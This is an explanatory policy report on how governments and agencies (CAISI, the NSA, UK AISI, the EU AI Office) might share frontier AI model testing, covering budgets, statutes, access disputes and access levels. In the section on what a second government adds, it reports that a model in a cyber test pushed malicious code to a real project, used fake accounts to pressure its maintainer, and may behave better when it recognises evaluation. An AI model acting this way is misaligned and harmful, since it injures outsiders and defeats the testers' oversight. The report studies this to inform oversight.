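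Both bodies have partly made up for their limited access to classified knowledge. CAISI borrows specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce, and UK AISI can draw on the NCSC. This seems to work well for hacking, where much of the expertise isn't secret. For nuclear weapons, a civilian tester would have to rely on the agency that holds the secrets to decide what counts as a dangerous answer.

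Civilian control doesn't make a test safe, either. UK AISI's own incident was among those Narayan (2026) reported to Parliament in September in *Artificial intelligence update*. On 1 October the institute published an account of the changes it had made to secure its evaluations and of "the work that remains".

### Senator Budd's case for publication

A senator from the president's party objected to the reported order to stop publishing. On 26 June 2026, Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, asking them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026).

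Budd gave two main reasons for publishing findings. Publication helps other researchers and companies build better tests, which strengthens an industry the administration wants to lead the world. CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had also exposed security flaws in the Chinese company's models, so American businesses could avoid them. Both arguments are about competition rather than a public right to know, which was probably wise given the readers.

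The administration doesn't appear to have answered in public, so the security counterargument has to come from elsewhere. Thieves can use published scores to choose which model to steal, and rival governments can use them to judge how far behind they are. A detailed account of a test can help a company train its next model to pass, or help an attacker copy the method. UK AISI accepts this argument enough to withhold some of its own results. Budd also accepts part of it, calling the NSA's expertise "critical" in the letter and conceding that adversaries may try to steal American technology or poison the data that models learn from.

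The disagreement is therefore over which results to withhold and who decides. Budd reads the June order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with researchers.

For Chinese models with public weights, Budd clearly has the stronger argument. Anyone can look for flaws in these models, so keeping American findings secret would mostly leave American customers uninformed. Publishing the Zero Energy report also looks right, though it is a harder case. OpenAI had already announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was critically good at hacking, so a foreign spy learned little from the scores, while defenders got independent evidence of how quickly and cheaply a hardened network could be breached. The security argument against publication is strongest for a model that its developer has not announced. The existence of the ability may itself be secret, and defenders can't do much with the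 news unless they also learn what to fix.

### Would a statute help?

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the US House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 to advance a bill that would write CAISI into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, from California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, but only a third more than CAISI has this year with its loan, and less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

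Obernolte called the sum "insufficient", proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal. According to Transformer, he did so because a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. That limit may matter as much as the money, because the centre depends on such experts.

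The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have talked about moving it to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote business and might not welcome bad news about an American product. The War Department seems a poor solution to that problem, because it wants to use the models and includes the NSA.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Every frontier company would need one of these auditors but could ignore its advice. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Most Democrats did not support the draft because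 of that provision, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another bill, the American AI Security Act, followed on 18 September (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026).

Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), and any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends has to start again. The unanimous committee vote suggests the narrower CAISI bill could survive the change.

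The British government promised to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the law might not have given it a right to see models. In October 2026 Narayan said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". The plans in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) include possible changes to the rules under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so that serious AI incidents and near misses are reported. Such reports would be useful to the institute, but they would arrive after something had gone wrong.

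The campaign group ControlAI wants Parliament to make UK AISI the regulator, with powers to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* more cautiously suggests that frontier AI may eventually need a new regulator. There is a good reason to keep testing separate from regulation. Companies now give UK AISI, which can't punish them, versions of their models without safeguards. If the testers could block a release, a company's lawyers would want to approve everything they saw. But a law could give UK AISI a right of access and leave the decision on release to a minister. That would fit the Commons committee's view that the government, answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks are acceptable.

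A statute would fix some of the weaknesses better than others. It could protect CAISI from abolition by memo and require it to publish. It would not have saved Burns's job unless it also fixed the director's term or limited the grounds for dismissal. It could raise the budget, but not the number of people who understand frontier models. A British law would also have less reach than an American one, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could refuse and release its model everywhere else, and attackers abroad could still use it against British networks.

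## How could intelligence agencies and new bodies share the work?

Intelligence agencies and the new evaluation bodies have nearly opposite strengths, so most proposals combine them. This table compares them as of late 2026, with the NSA as the main example of an intelligence agency and CAISI and UK AISI as the new bodies.

| | Intelligence agency | New evaluation body |
|---|---|---|
| Classified knowledge | Strong: gathers and guards secrets itself | Weak: depends on other agencies for them |
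| AI expertise | Mixed: knows how to hack with models, less about how they work | Good but thin: hires from AI companies, with few people per method |
| Breadth of risks | Narrow: specialises in hacking | Wide: also covers biology, chemistry and loss of control |
| Conflict of interest | Serious: can use the model and any flaws it finds | Milder: runs no operations, but its government wants domestic companies to do well |
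| Openness | Low: keeps its tests and threshold secret | Moderate: publishes some results when officials allow it |
| Secure facilities | Strong: already runs classified networks | Weak: mostly tests on companies' servers |
| Companies' trust | Mixed: companies brief it, but it may want the model for itself | Fairly good: can't punish them, though its government can |

Lending staff and facilities would fix some of these weaknesses. The NSA can lend a secure room and staff who know the secrets, and CAISI can lend scientists who know how companies train models. Lending doesn't do much about a conflict of interest, which stays with whoever chooses the tests and writes up the results.

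The designs below therefore differ mainly in who is in charge and where the weights are kept. Some entries on weights are inferences, because several proposals don't specify a location.

| Design | Holds the weights | Tests | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre under the director of national intelligence | probably the government, for secret tests | intelligence staff | centre, to the White House |
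| Civilian lead with cleared specialists | company, except for some classified tests | CAISI and borrowed specialists | CAISI, to the company, the White House and sometimes the public |
| Intelligence lead that consults civilians | not public | NSA, with the other lead agencies | government, to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| New national laboratory | company or laboratory, by agreement | laboratory scientists | laboratory, to its sponsoring department and in journals |
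| Energy Department programme | department, if it asks for them | department, plus outsiders where feasible | department, to the company and Congress |
| Separate review office | company | company, using the office's test | company, to the office |

### A centre under the director of national intelligence

During the May 2026 dispute over who should test models, the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The June executive order didn't create one.

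The director coordinates the intelligence agencies and would presumably borrow their staff for a centre, as the National Counterterrorism Center does. That has some advantages over giving the job to the NSA. The centre could draw on the Energy Department's intelligence office to cover nuclear weapons as well as hacking, and its managers would be a step removed from the people who break into foreign networks. Uren thought the idea made "a lot of sense" because of the agencies' expertise, although he opposed giving them the whole job.

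Commerce officials objected that companies would stop volunteering their models and that other countries would think the United States had turned safety testing into a weapon. The first prediction looks weaker now, since the leading companies kept briefing the NSA after the June order gave it the main role. A newer problem is that the current director, Jay Clayton, also leads President Trump's AI task force, so a centre under him would produce evidence about models for an official who also coordinates policy on them.

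### A civilian lead that calls in specialists

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would write CAISI into law, comes closest to this design. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let companies volunteer for classified or unclassified tests covering hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. CAISI's director would have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and members of the intelligence community.

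The director would also have to publish a definition of the AI systems the law covers, in coordination with the director of national intelligence and others. By contrast, the NSA's threshold under Executive Order 14409 is secret. The bill would also give the centre a place in any White House process on AI policy and let it send its assessments directly to the National Security Council. Both could have helped CAISI in June, when its test results had little influence on the decision to restrict Mythos 5.

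When a company gives the centre information, the bill bars every level of government from using it to regulate the company's related activities. This is meant to reassure companies and should make them more candid. But if "information" covers the model itself, or what the centre learns from it, the centre could find that a model is dangerous and officials would still have no new basis for restricting it.

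The NSA also doesn't have to lend staff when it is consulted. The bill would let the centre hire at most 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, a small number for so many kinds of danger, and would cap their pay at the vice president's salary. It doesn't specifically provide secure computers either. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities, so that a civilian body could hold a model's weights for a classified test without handing them to an agency that might want to use them.

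### How Britain does it

In Britain, a civilian body already leads AI evaluation with help from intelligence agencies, though no statute requires this. UK AISI is part of the science and technology department, while GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC cyber centre, answers to the foreign secretary. GCHQ has had influence from the start through its director, Anne Keast-Butler, who sat on the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute in 2023.

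On the Zero Energy range, for instance, the institute tested and published, while the NCSC reviewed the design and advised defenders. Transformer cites this kind of partnership as one reason UK AISI has more influence in its government than CAISI has in Washington.

Intelligence officers can thus improve a test without controlling it. The NCSC is also a better partner than the hacking side of GCHQ, because its job is to get flaws fixed. But both are parts of the same agency, so a software flaw that the institute reports to the NCSC could reach people who want to exploit it. GCHQ's procedure for such flaws, made public in 2018, presumes that they will be disclosed unless there is reason not to, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees it. This offers some protection, although GCHQ is still overseeing its own decisions.

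### An intelligence lead that consults civilians

This is the American arrangement under the June order. Its main attraction is speed, because the NSA already had secure computers and experienced hackers when Trump signed the order. Transformer wrote in July that CAISI would also reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the order, which relies on existing budgets, left unclear what resources agencies would have for technical work such as benchmarking and what roles they would play in it. The research service also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. Any central tester, including a civilian one, would face this risk, which is a reason against collecting weights in one place when a login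 to the company's servers would be enough.

Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, collected comments from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, who broadly welcomed the order but pointed to several gaps:

- The NSA's threshold ought to take account of biology, chemistry, nuclear dangers and automated AI research as well as hacking.
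- Companies use their most capable models internally long before releasing them, and never release some of them. The government's period of access comes before a release to partners, so a model that stays inside the company may never reach the testers.
- The benchmarking has no apparent role for independent outside testers, and government staff may not keep up with the number of new models.
- The framework should spell out what companies must do about a finding before they release the model further.

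The NSA could close most of these gaps while keeping the lead. Giving the civilians enough power to correct the NSA would be harder. One modest remedy would be to let CAISI's cleared staff see the classified questions and scores, and to require the NSA to answer their objections in writing. NIST's advisers asked for something similar after the Dual_EC affair.

### A new national laboratory

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a non-profit laboratory that works mainly for a sponsoring agency. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is an example. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC for the Commerce Department that CAISI would oversee.

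The main argument for the laboratory is about hiring. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for nearly all federal employees, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. Some researchers also own shares in private companies, which complicates government employment. An FFRDC can offer higher pay than the civil service and, unlike many company jobs, the freedom to publish. The proposal cites senior industry researchers who have been looking for university posts despite the much lower pay, which suggests that the freedom to publish attracts some of them.

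The laboratory would measure what models can do, look for backdoors and jailbreaks, and respond quickly to urgent security problems. Much of this work requires no classified information, but some staff would need clearances, for example to test whether a model could leak particular classified data. The laboratory would mostly experiment on models that companies had already trained, and its computing would cost millions of dollars a year. The proposal doesn't settle whether companies would hand over the weights of closed models.

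A prototype of the proposed body would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, already more than CAISI's whole budget for 2026. The proposal compares the full version to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year. Congress could get fairly close to that scale by enlarging CAISI instead. FedScoop reported that the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. But the extra money wouldn't by itself free CAISI from federal pay limits.

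A serious objection is that a new laboratory would take too long to set up. Commerce took 17 months to get from its first notice about its existing cybersecurity FFRDC, in April 2013, to awarding the contract to run it, in September 2014. AI models needed only seven months to get from UK AISI's easier cyber range to reliably beating Zero Energy. A laboratory that Congress approved today would be designing its first tests for models that nobody has seen yet.

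FFRDCs have also had problems that are relevant here. The Federation of American Scientists recounts complaints that the Energy Department micromanaged its laboratories, that agencies renewed contracts without properly considering alternatives, and that laboratories drifted beyond their original missions. The proposed laboratory would have an awkward mix of missions from the start, since it would support American AI exports as well as find faults in American models. It would be more independent if another organization did the export work.

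The government could save time by using laboratories it already has, and existing FFRDCs might also serve as independent assessors. The Energy Department's laboratories have classified computers and nuclear expertise. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations* describes the TEST AI Act, which would give these laboratories a large part in a pilot "testbed" for improving the standards used to assess AI. The pilot would combine Energy's facilities with NIST's skill at measurement, but it would be much more limited than a permanent service that tests every new model.

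### An Energy Department programme or a review office

Some members of Congress want to replace voluntary testing with mandatory testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and to supply the code, training data and weights if the department needed them. A company that refused couldn't release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

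The department would run classified tests, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, "to the extent feasible", outside assessors. It would give each company a formal report and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, updated every year. The bill penalises companies that refuse the test, but a bad result wouldn't itself bring a penalty or stop a release.

The Energy Department suits this job better than the NSA in one respect, since hacking foreign networks isn't its business. But it is a keen user of AI, as the demand for o3 at the weapons laboratories showed, and a legal right to demand model weights would give it far more access than most tests need. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, records an earlier, defunct bill that combined risk evaluation with developing AI for science and national security, at $2.4 billion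 a year for five years. A department with that much funding tied to AI might not evaluate it strictly.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced, took a different route and died with the last Congress. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under an official whom the Senate had to confirm. (In the Great American AI Act draft, by contrast, the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).) The review would have worked like this:

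1. The office designs a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks. It measures them against what a person could do without the model.
2. The developer runs the test and sends in the results.
3. If the office decides to review the model, it has 90 days to grade the results against a standard rubric.
4. It can prohibit release if the company hasn't reduced the risks enough. It must explain why, and the company can ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

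Under this design the weights normally stay with the company, so they are less exposed than under the others. The drawback is that the company knows the test questions in advance and reports its own results. The office could demand further materials, but only if it already suspected a problem.

### The Huawei precedent

Britain has let a company pay for the inspection of its own product before. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre's staff, who worked for Huawei but held high-level British security clearances, examined the source code of equipment used in British networks.

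In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that Huawei was in effect policing itself and recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff. The government left them on Huawei's payroll but set up an oversight board in 2014. GCHQ's head of cybersecurity, who later led the NCSC, chaired the board, which also included Huawei, government departments and network operators. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

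According to the board's 2019 report, the centre had told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in the previous year. In the software for one kind of mobile base station, it found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, which made it hard to be sure of patching them all. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and didn't believe that the Chinese state had planted the defects. An intelligence official chaired the board when it published these findings, so a body led by an intelligence official can still publish what it finds.

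But the inspectors had trouble confirming that the code they read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software didn't reliably produce the same result. They also couldn't make Huawei fix what they found. The 2019 report recorded no material progress on the problems raised the year before and offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions on Huawei's supply of chips prompted that decision, rather than the centre's findings.

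AI testers face a similar matching problem, because a company can change its model between the test and the launch. They could ask for a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any weight does, and compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. Someone they trust would have to watch the company compute both. If the fingerprints differed, the testers would know that their results might be out of date, but not whether the released model was more dangerous.

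### One model, two designs

Suppose a company has a model that can break into well-defended networks and help a novice with dangerous biology. The company plans to give the model to selected partners on 1 June.

Under the June order, the company asks whether the model is "covered", and the NSA's hacking benchmark shows that it is. The government can then have access from 2 May. NSA specialists spend the month testing the model's hacking skill. The order doesn't require anyone to test its biological knowledge, but CAISI can do so under its own agreement with the company if it has the staff. Officials then help choose the partners with cybersecurity in mind. They might favour a bank or power company, which would get the model's biological knowledge along with its hacking skill. CAISI might have evidence that this is a bad idea, but the order gives it no part in the choice.

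If a civilian body took the lead, much as the House bill proposes, a single agreement could cover both dangers. CAISI would run the unclassified tests on the company's servers and bring in biologists with security clearances to judge the answers that touch on secrets. If the NSA needed to test the model against a classified network, it could host a copy and delete it afterwards. Because one team would see all the results, it could advise the company to leave the biology filters on in the version for cybersecurity partners. The company could ignore that advice, since the bill gives CAISI no enforcement power.

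The designs differ more if the model's hacking score falls just short of the NSA's secret threshold. The order's special access and partner selection then don't apply, however dangerous the model's biological capabilities are, but the civilian team would still test those capabilities.

But the civilian version depends on available specialists who already have clearances, since a biologist who applied for one in May would probably get it too late. Rosen and O'Brien recommend a reserve of pre-cleared experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Such a reserve would also be useful for ordinary testing. The NSA would also have to spare good people for work that another agency directs. The House bill relies on the NSA's willingness to do so, while Romney's bill would have required the NSA and seven other named agencies each to send the review office at least one employee for at least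 a year.

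## Should other governments' evaluators be admitted?

AI companies sell their models worldwide, and one of the most experienced testers of American models, UK AISI, is British. Most proposals for sharing the testing nevertheless assume that all the testers answer to one government. UK AISI can examine American models only while the companies that make them agree, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to delay its access.

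### The dispute of September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September, but only to American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had released a model without submitting it to UK AISI. Anthropic gave no reason, according to *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week, so it still had access to at least one American company's models.

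A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Kelly noted had all launched on 22 September.

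A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official also said that the US went first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. This seems inconsistent with the British test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with it. President Trump had made a broader objection, that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

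*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a worry in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. The Financial Times reported fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The British government was much milder in public, and insisted that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

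On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request. It also reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

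Butcher also presents Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as a response to the White House. The dates fit only if officials had approached the company at least three weeks before Politico found out. That is quite possible, since Anthropic's launch announcement mentioned coordinating with the US government on wider access.

The reversal came too late for a pre-release test of Mythos 5.1 or the three models launched on 22 September. The best evidence that access has since resumed is that OpenAI gave UK AISI four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, because the parallel investigations that the company and the institute published on 23 October concerned Mythos 5, a model from June.

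### What a second government adds

Those investigations give some idea of what Britain missed. In the worst case from UK AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders. If that count covers the same tests as AISI's total of ten runs out of 122, the other models took such actions in one of their 79 runs, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5.

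Mythos 5.1 was the next model in that line. In August, British evaluators could have used a test that had already provoked the behaviour to check whether it persisted.

The institute then rebuilt the incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for believing so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic could have run much of this work on Claude, but it is in a worse position to investigate its competitors' unreleased models.

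Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the rival explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. The difference matters because if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good results don't show how it will behave with customers. A company examining its own product alone might have settled on one explanation without anyone contesting it.

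The second evaluator doesn't have to be foreign for any of this, since CAISI could do the same work if it had the staff. But an ally has one advantage, because American officials can't order it to stop publishing. They reportedly gave CAISI that order in June. While the American testing framework remains secret, a British report may be the only government assessment of an American model that the public can read. The September episode shows that this check is weak, because the White House could ask the companies to withhold their models from UK AISI without having any authority over the institute. Since the White House can do this again, the institute also has a reason to be tactful about the American government.

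A simpler argument for admitting other governments' evaluators is that their countries face the same danger. Attackers can use American models against a British hospital whether or not British testers have seen those models. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Such attacks also endanger the United States, because the two countries share intelligence and a breach in London can expose American secrets.

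### Leaks, unpatched systems and advantage

The official's concern about American systems deserves to be taken seriously. Mythos had found flaws in classified US networks within hours, and the US and British governments use much of the same software. A British tester using a model with its safeguards removed could find a flaw that American agencies hadn't yet fixed, and GCHQ might learn of it.

Still, allied testers are a small part of this danger. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that in early June Anthropic expanded the pool of trusted partners for its Mythos models to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. When that many organisations have a model, withholding it from one government laboratory does little to keep the model's discoveries secret. The concern makes more sense for Mythos 5.1, which no foreign organisation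 had at launch.

The risk that the model itself will leak is a weaker objection if the ally accesses it through the company's servers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (quoted by Butcher). If he is right, a thief would do better to attack the company than a British institute that never holds the weights. The institute does hold test results, however, and an account of how to make a model misbehave would be worth stealing. Its record on containment is also mixed, although since July it has no longer given models internet access by default.

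An ally might also use early access to help its own industry. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that being close to the US government can similarly help an AI company win contracts. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and an American developer could reasonably want a promise that nothing UK AISI learns will reach those companies. Britain's campaign for international safety standards is another reason for suspicion, since unflattering results about American models would help its case.

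Joint testing would address some of these concerns. If CAISI and UK AISI tested an American model together, as they did before CAISI was renamed, American officials would know everything their allies knew about it and could challenge a slanted finding before publication.

### Testing in turn

According to the official, the September request was only that Britain get the models after the Americans had finished. The June executive order also puts the US government first by default.

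Giving an ally access second helps only with unpatched systems. It doesn't address leaks or commercial advantage, because the ally eventually gets the same model. Even for unpatched systems, the benefit depends on how quickly agencies can act. The order allows at most 30 days, and the Brennan Center notes that fixes take time to roll out after the testers and the company agree on what is wrong. An agency that finds a vulnerability on day 25 probably won't have fixed it by day 30.

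Who loses time depends on whether the company moves its launch date. Suppose it plans to launch to partners and the public together on a fixed day, and American testers use all 30 days before that. UK AISI then has no time to test before release. For it to get the four days it had with GPT-6.2 Astra, the company would have to launch four days late or the Americans would have to finish four days early. If UK AISI and the Americans tested at the same time, neither change would be needed.

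A wait that continues after launch is worse. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks later, in mid-November. At that pace, an ally that began testing 30 days after launch would lose about two-fifths of the time before the next version replaced the model. Meanwhile, its networks would be exposed to the public version. American testers could reduce that harm by promptly telling allies about flaws in software both use, but no published rule requires them to.

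A narrower delay would make more sense. The American concern is about hacking, so the company could immediately give UK AISI a version with cyber safeguards on, for tests of biological risk and loss of control. It could withhold the version without those safeguards for a short, fixed period. This would still postpone an especially revealing test, because Mythos 5's worst behaviour appeared in a hacking test with the safeguards off.

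### The June restriction on foreign nationals

The companies were free to refuse the September request, at least formally, but they had seen a binding order in June. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". RUSI reports that the order explicitly included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

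The legal basis was export control, which governs technology as well as goods. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. The test was therefore nationality, and neither the person's employer nor their security clearance made any difference. The order was temporary, but its terms show how a rule aimed at adversaries can shut out allies:

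- A British scientist at UK AISI would lose access, even through a login to servers in the United States.
- The same scientist, lent to CAISI for a joint test, would lose it in Washington too.
- An American working for UK AISI could continue in principle, but the company would have to verify each user's citizenship and keep colleagues away from the screen.

Anthropic avoided such difficulties by switching off the models for every customer. A company that received the same order during a pre-release test would probably end the test.

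The Commerce Department could prevent this by issuing named allied evaluators a standing licence before any emergency. The licence could cover the whole institution and require it to vet its own staff, so that a new restriction on ordinary foreign customers would not affect its testers. Officials could still revoke the licence, but excluding an ally would then require a deliberate decision and could not happen by accident.

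Exclusion also has a strategic downside for the United States. RUSI argues that the June order and the American first look encourage Europeans to build their own models and push poorer countries towards Chinese models with public weights. A government that has lost access overnight has good reason not to rely on it again, but it is too early to measure the effect, and Europe was already pursuing technological independence before June.

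### Access by law in the European Union

The European Commission doesn't need an invitation. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, through its AI Office. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The Commission normally starts by demanding documents and information from the company under Article 91.
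2. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Either way, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.
3. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline.
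4. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. They need relevant expertise and must be independent of AI developers.
5. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is how it compares with the British and American arrangements:

| | UK AISI | US government, June 2026 order | European Commission, Article 92 |
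|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | company's consent | company's consent | statute |
| Usual timing | before release | up to 30 days before release to partners | after the model reaches the EU market |
| Criteria | private agreement | classified threshold | published in the Act |
| Penalty for refusal | none | none in the order | fine |

The provision on experts is unusual because it could give a university researcher access to a closed model without relying on the company's goodwill, although the Commission chooses the researcher and the questions.

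There is no well-known case of the Commission using Article 92 in its first four months, so nobody can yet tell how much access it will get in practice. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, and they might give it only the minimum the law requires. The Act's companion code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define it.

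Timing is a bigger limitation. The Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market, so the Commission probably had no power over Mythos 5.1 at launch, when it went only to American organisations. A European statute also can't override an American export order. A company subject to both would risk an EU fine if it refused access and American penalties if it granted it. It might well withdraw the model from Europe, leaving the Commission's experts with nothing to test. The Commission's legal access is harder to cancel informally than Britain's, but it still works best when Washington doesn't object.

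### Countries without frontier developers

The EU can threaten companies with fines because they want its 450 million customers. Britain has an experienced institute and is home to Google DeepMind, though an American company owns the lab. Most countries have neither kind of leverage, so companies would refuse if they asked for a copy of a frontier model, or even for early use of one.

Other governments' evaluators can test open-weight models without permission. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A laboratory in Chile or Kenya can therefore examine the best open models, including their internals, and learn roughly what attackers with closed models could do half a year ago. This helps with planning defences, but it can't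 reveal a fault specific to one company's new closed model.

For closed models, these countries would do better to ask for results than for access. A warning that a model can break into a common type of hospital system is more useful to a small health ministry than an account on the model. These countries could also ask companies to include local banks and power operators among the trusted partners, and to let local experts test models in languages that American and British testers don't speak. Companies have good reason to agree to the language testing, because it would give them findings they would struggle to get elsewhere, and most of the work would require only a login to the public version.

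On 30 November Burnham said he was opening UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. Britain can share its methods and train other countries' testers on its own authority, but it can't pass on its access to unreleased American models.

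## Can researchers study a full model without being able to take it?

Researchers can usually study a full model without being able to copy its weights. Experiments on the model's internals have to run on a computer that holds the weights, but the researchers who design them can work elsewhere. Companies and governments can arrange this in several ways. Each allows different experiments and requires trusting someone, though not always the researcher.

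### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL) as a reading of the "appropriate" access in the European code of practice. Each level includes everything in the one before:

| Level | What the tester can do | What the company discloses | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | question the model, versions saved during training and a safeguards-removed version; read the written reasoning; switch filters on and off | standing instructions, broad topics in the training data, how well the filters work | minor updates, low-risk models |
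| AL2 | fine-tune the model on the tester's own data; change how it picks each word; see next-word probabilities and the filters' verdicts | deployment settings, how the company ran its own tests | large jumps in ability |
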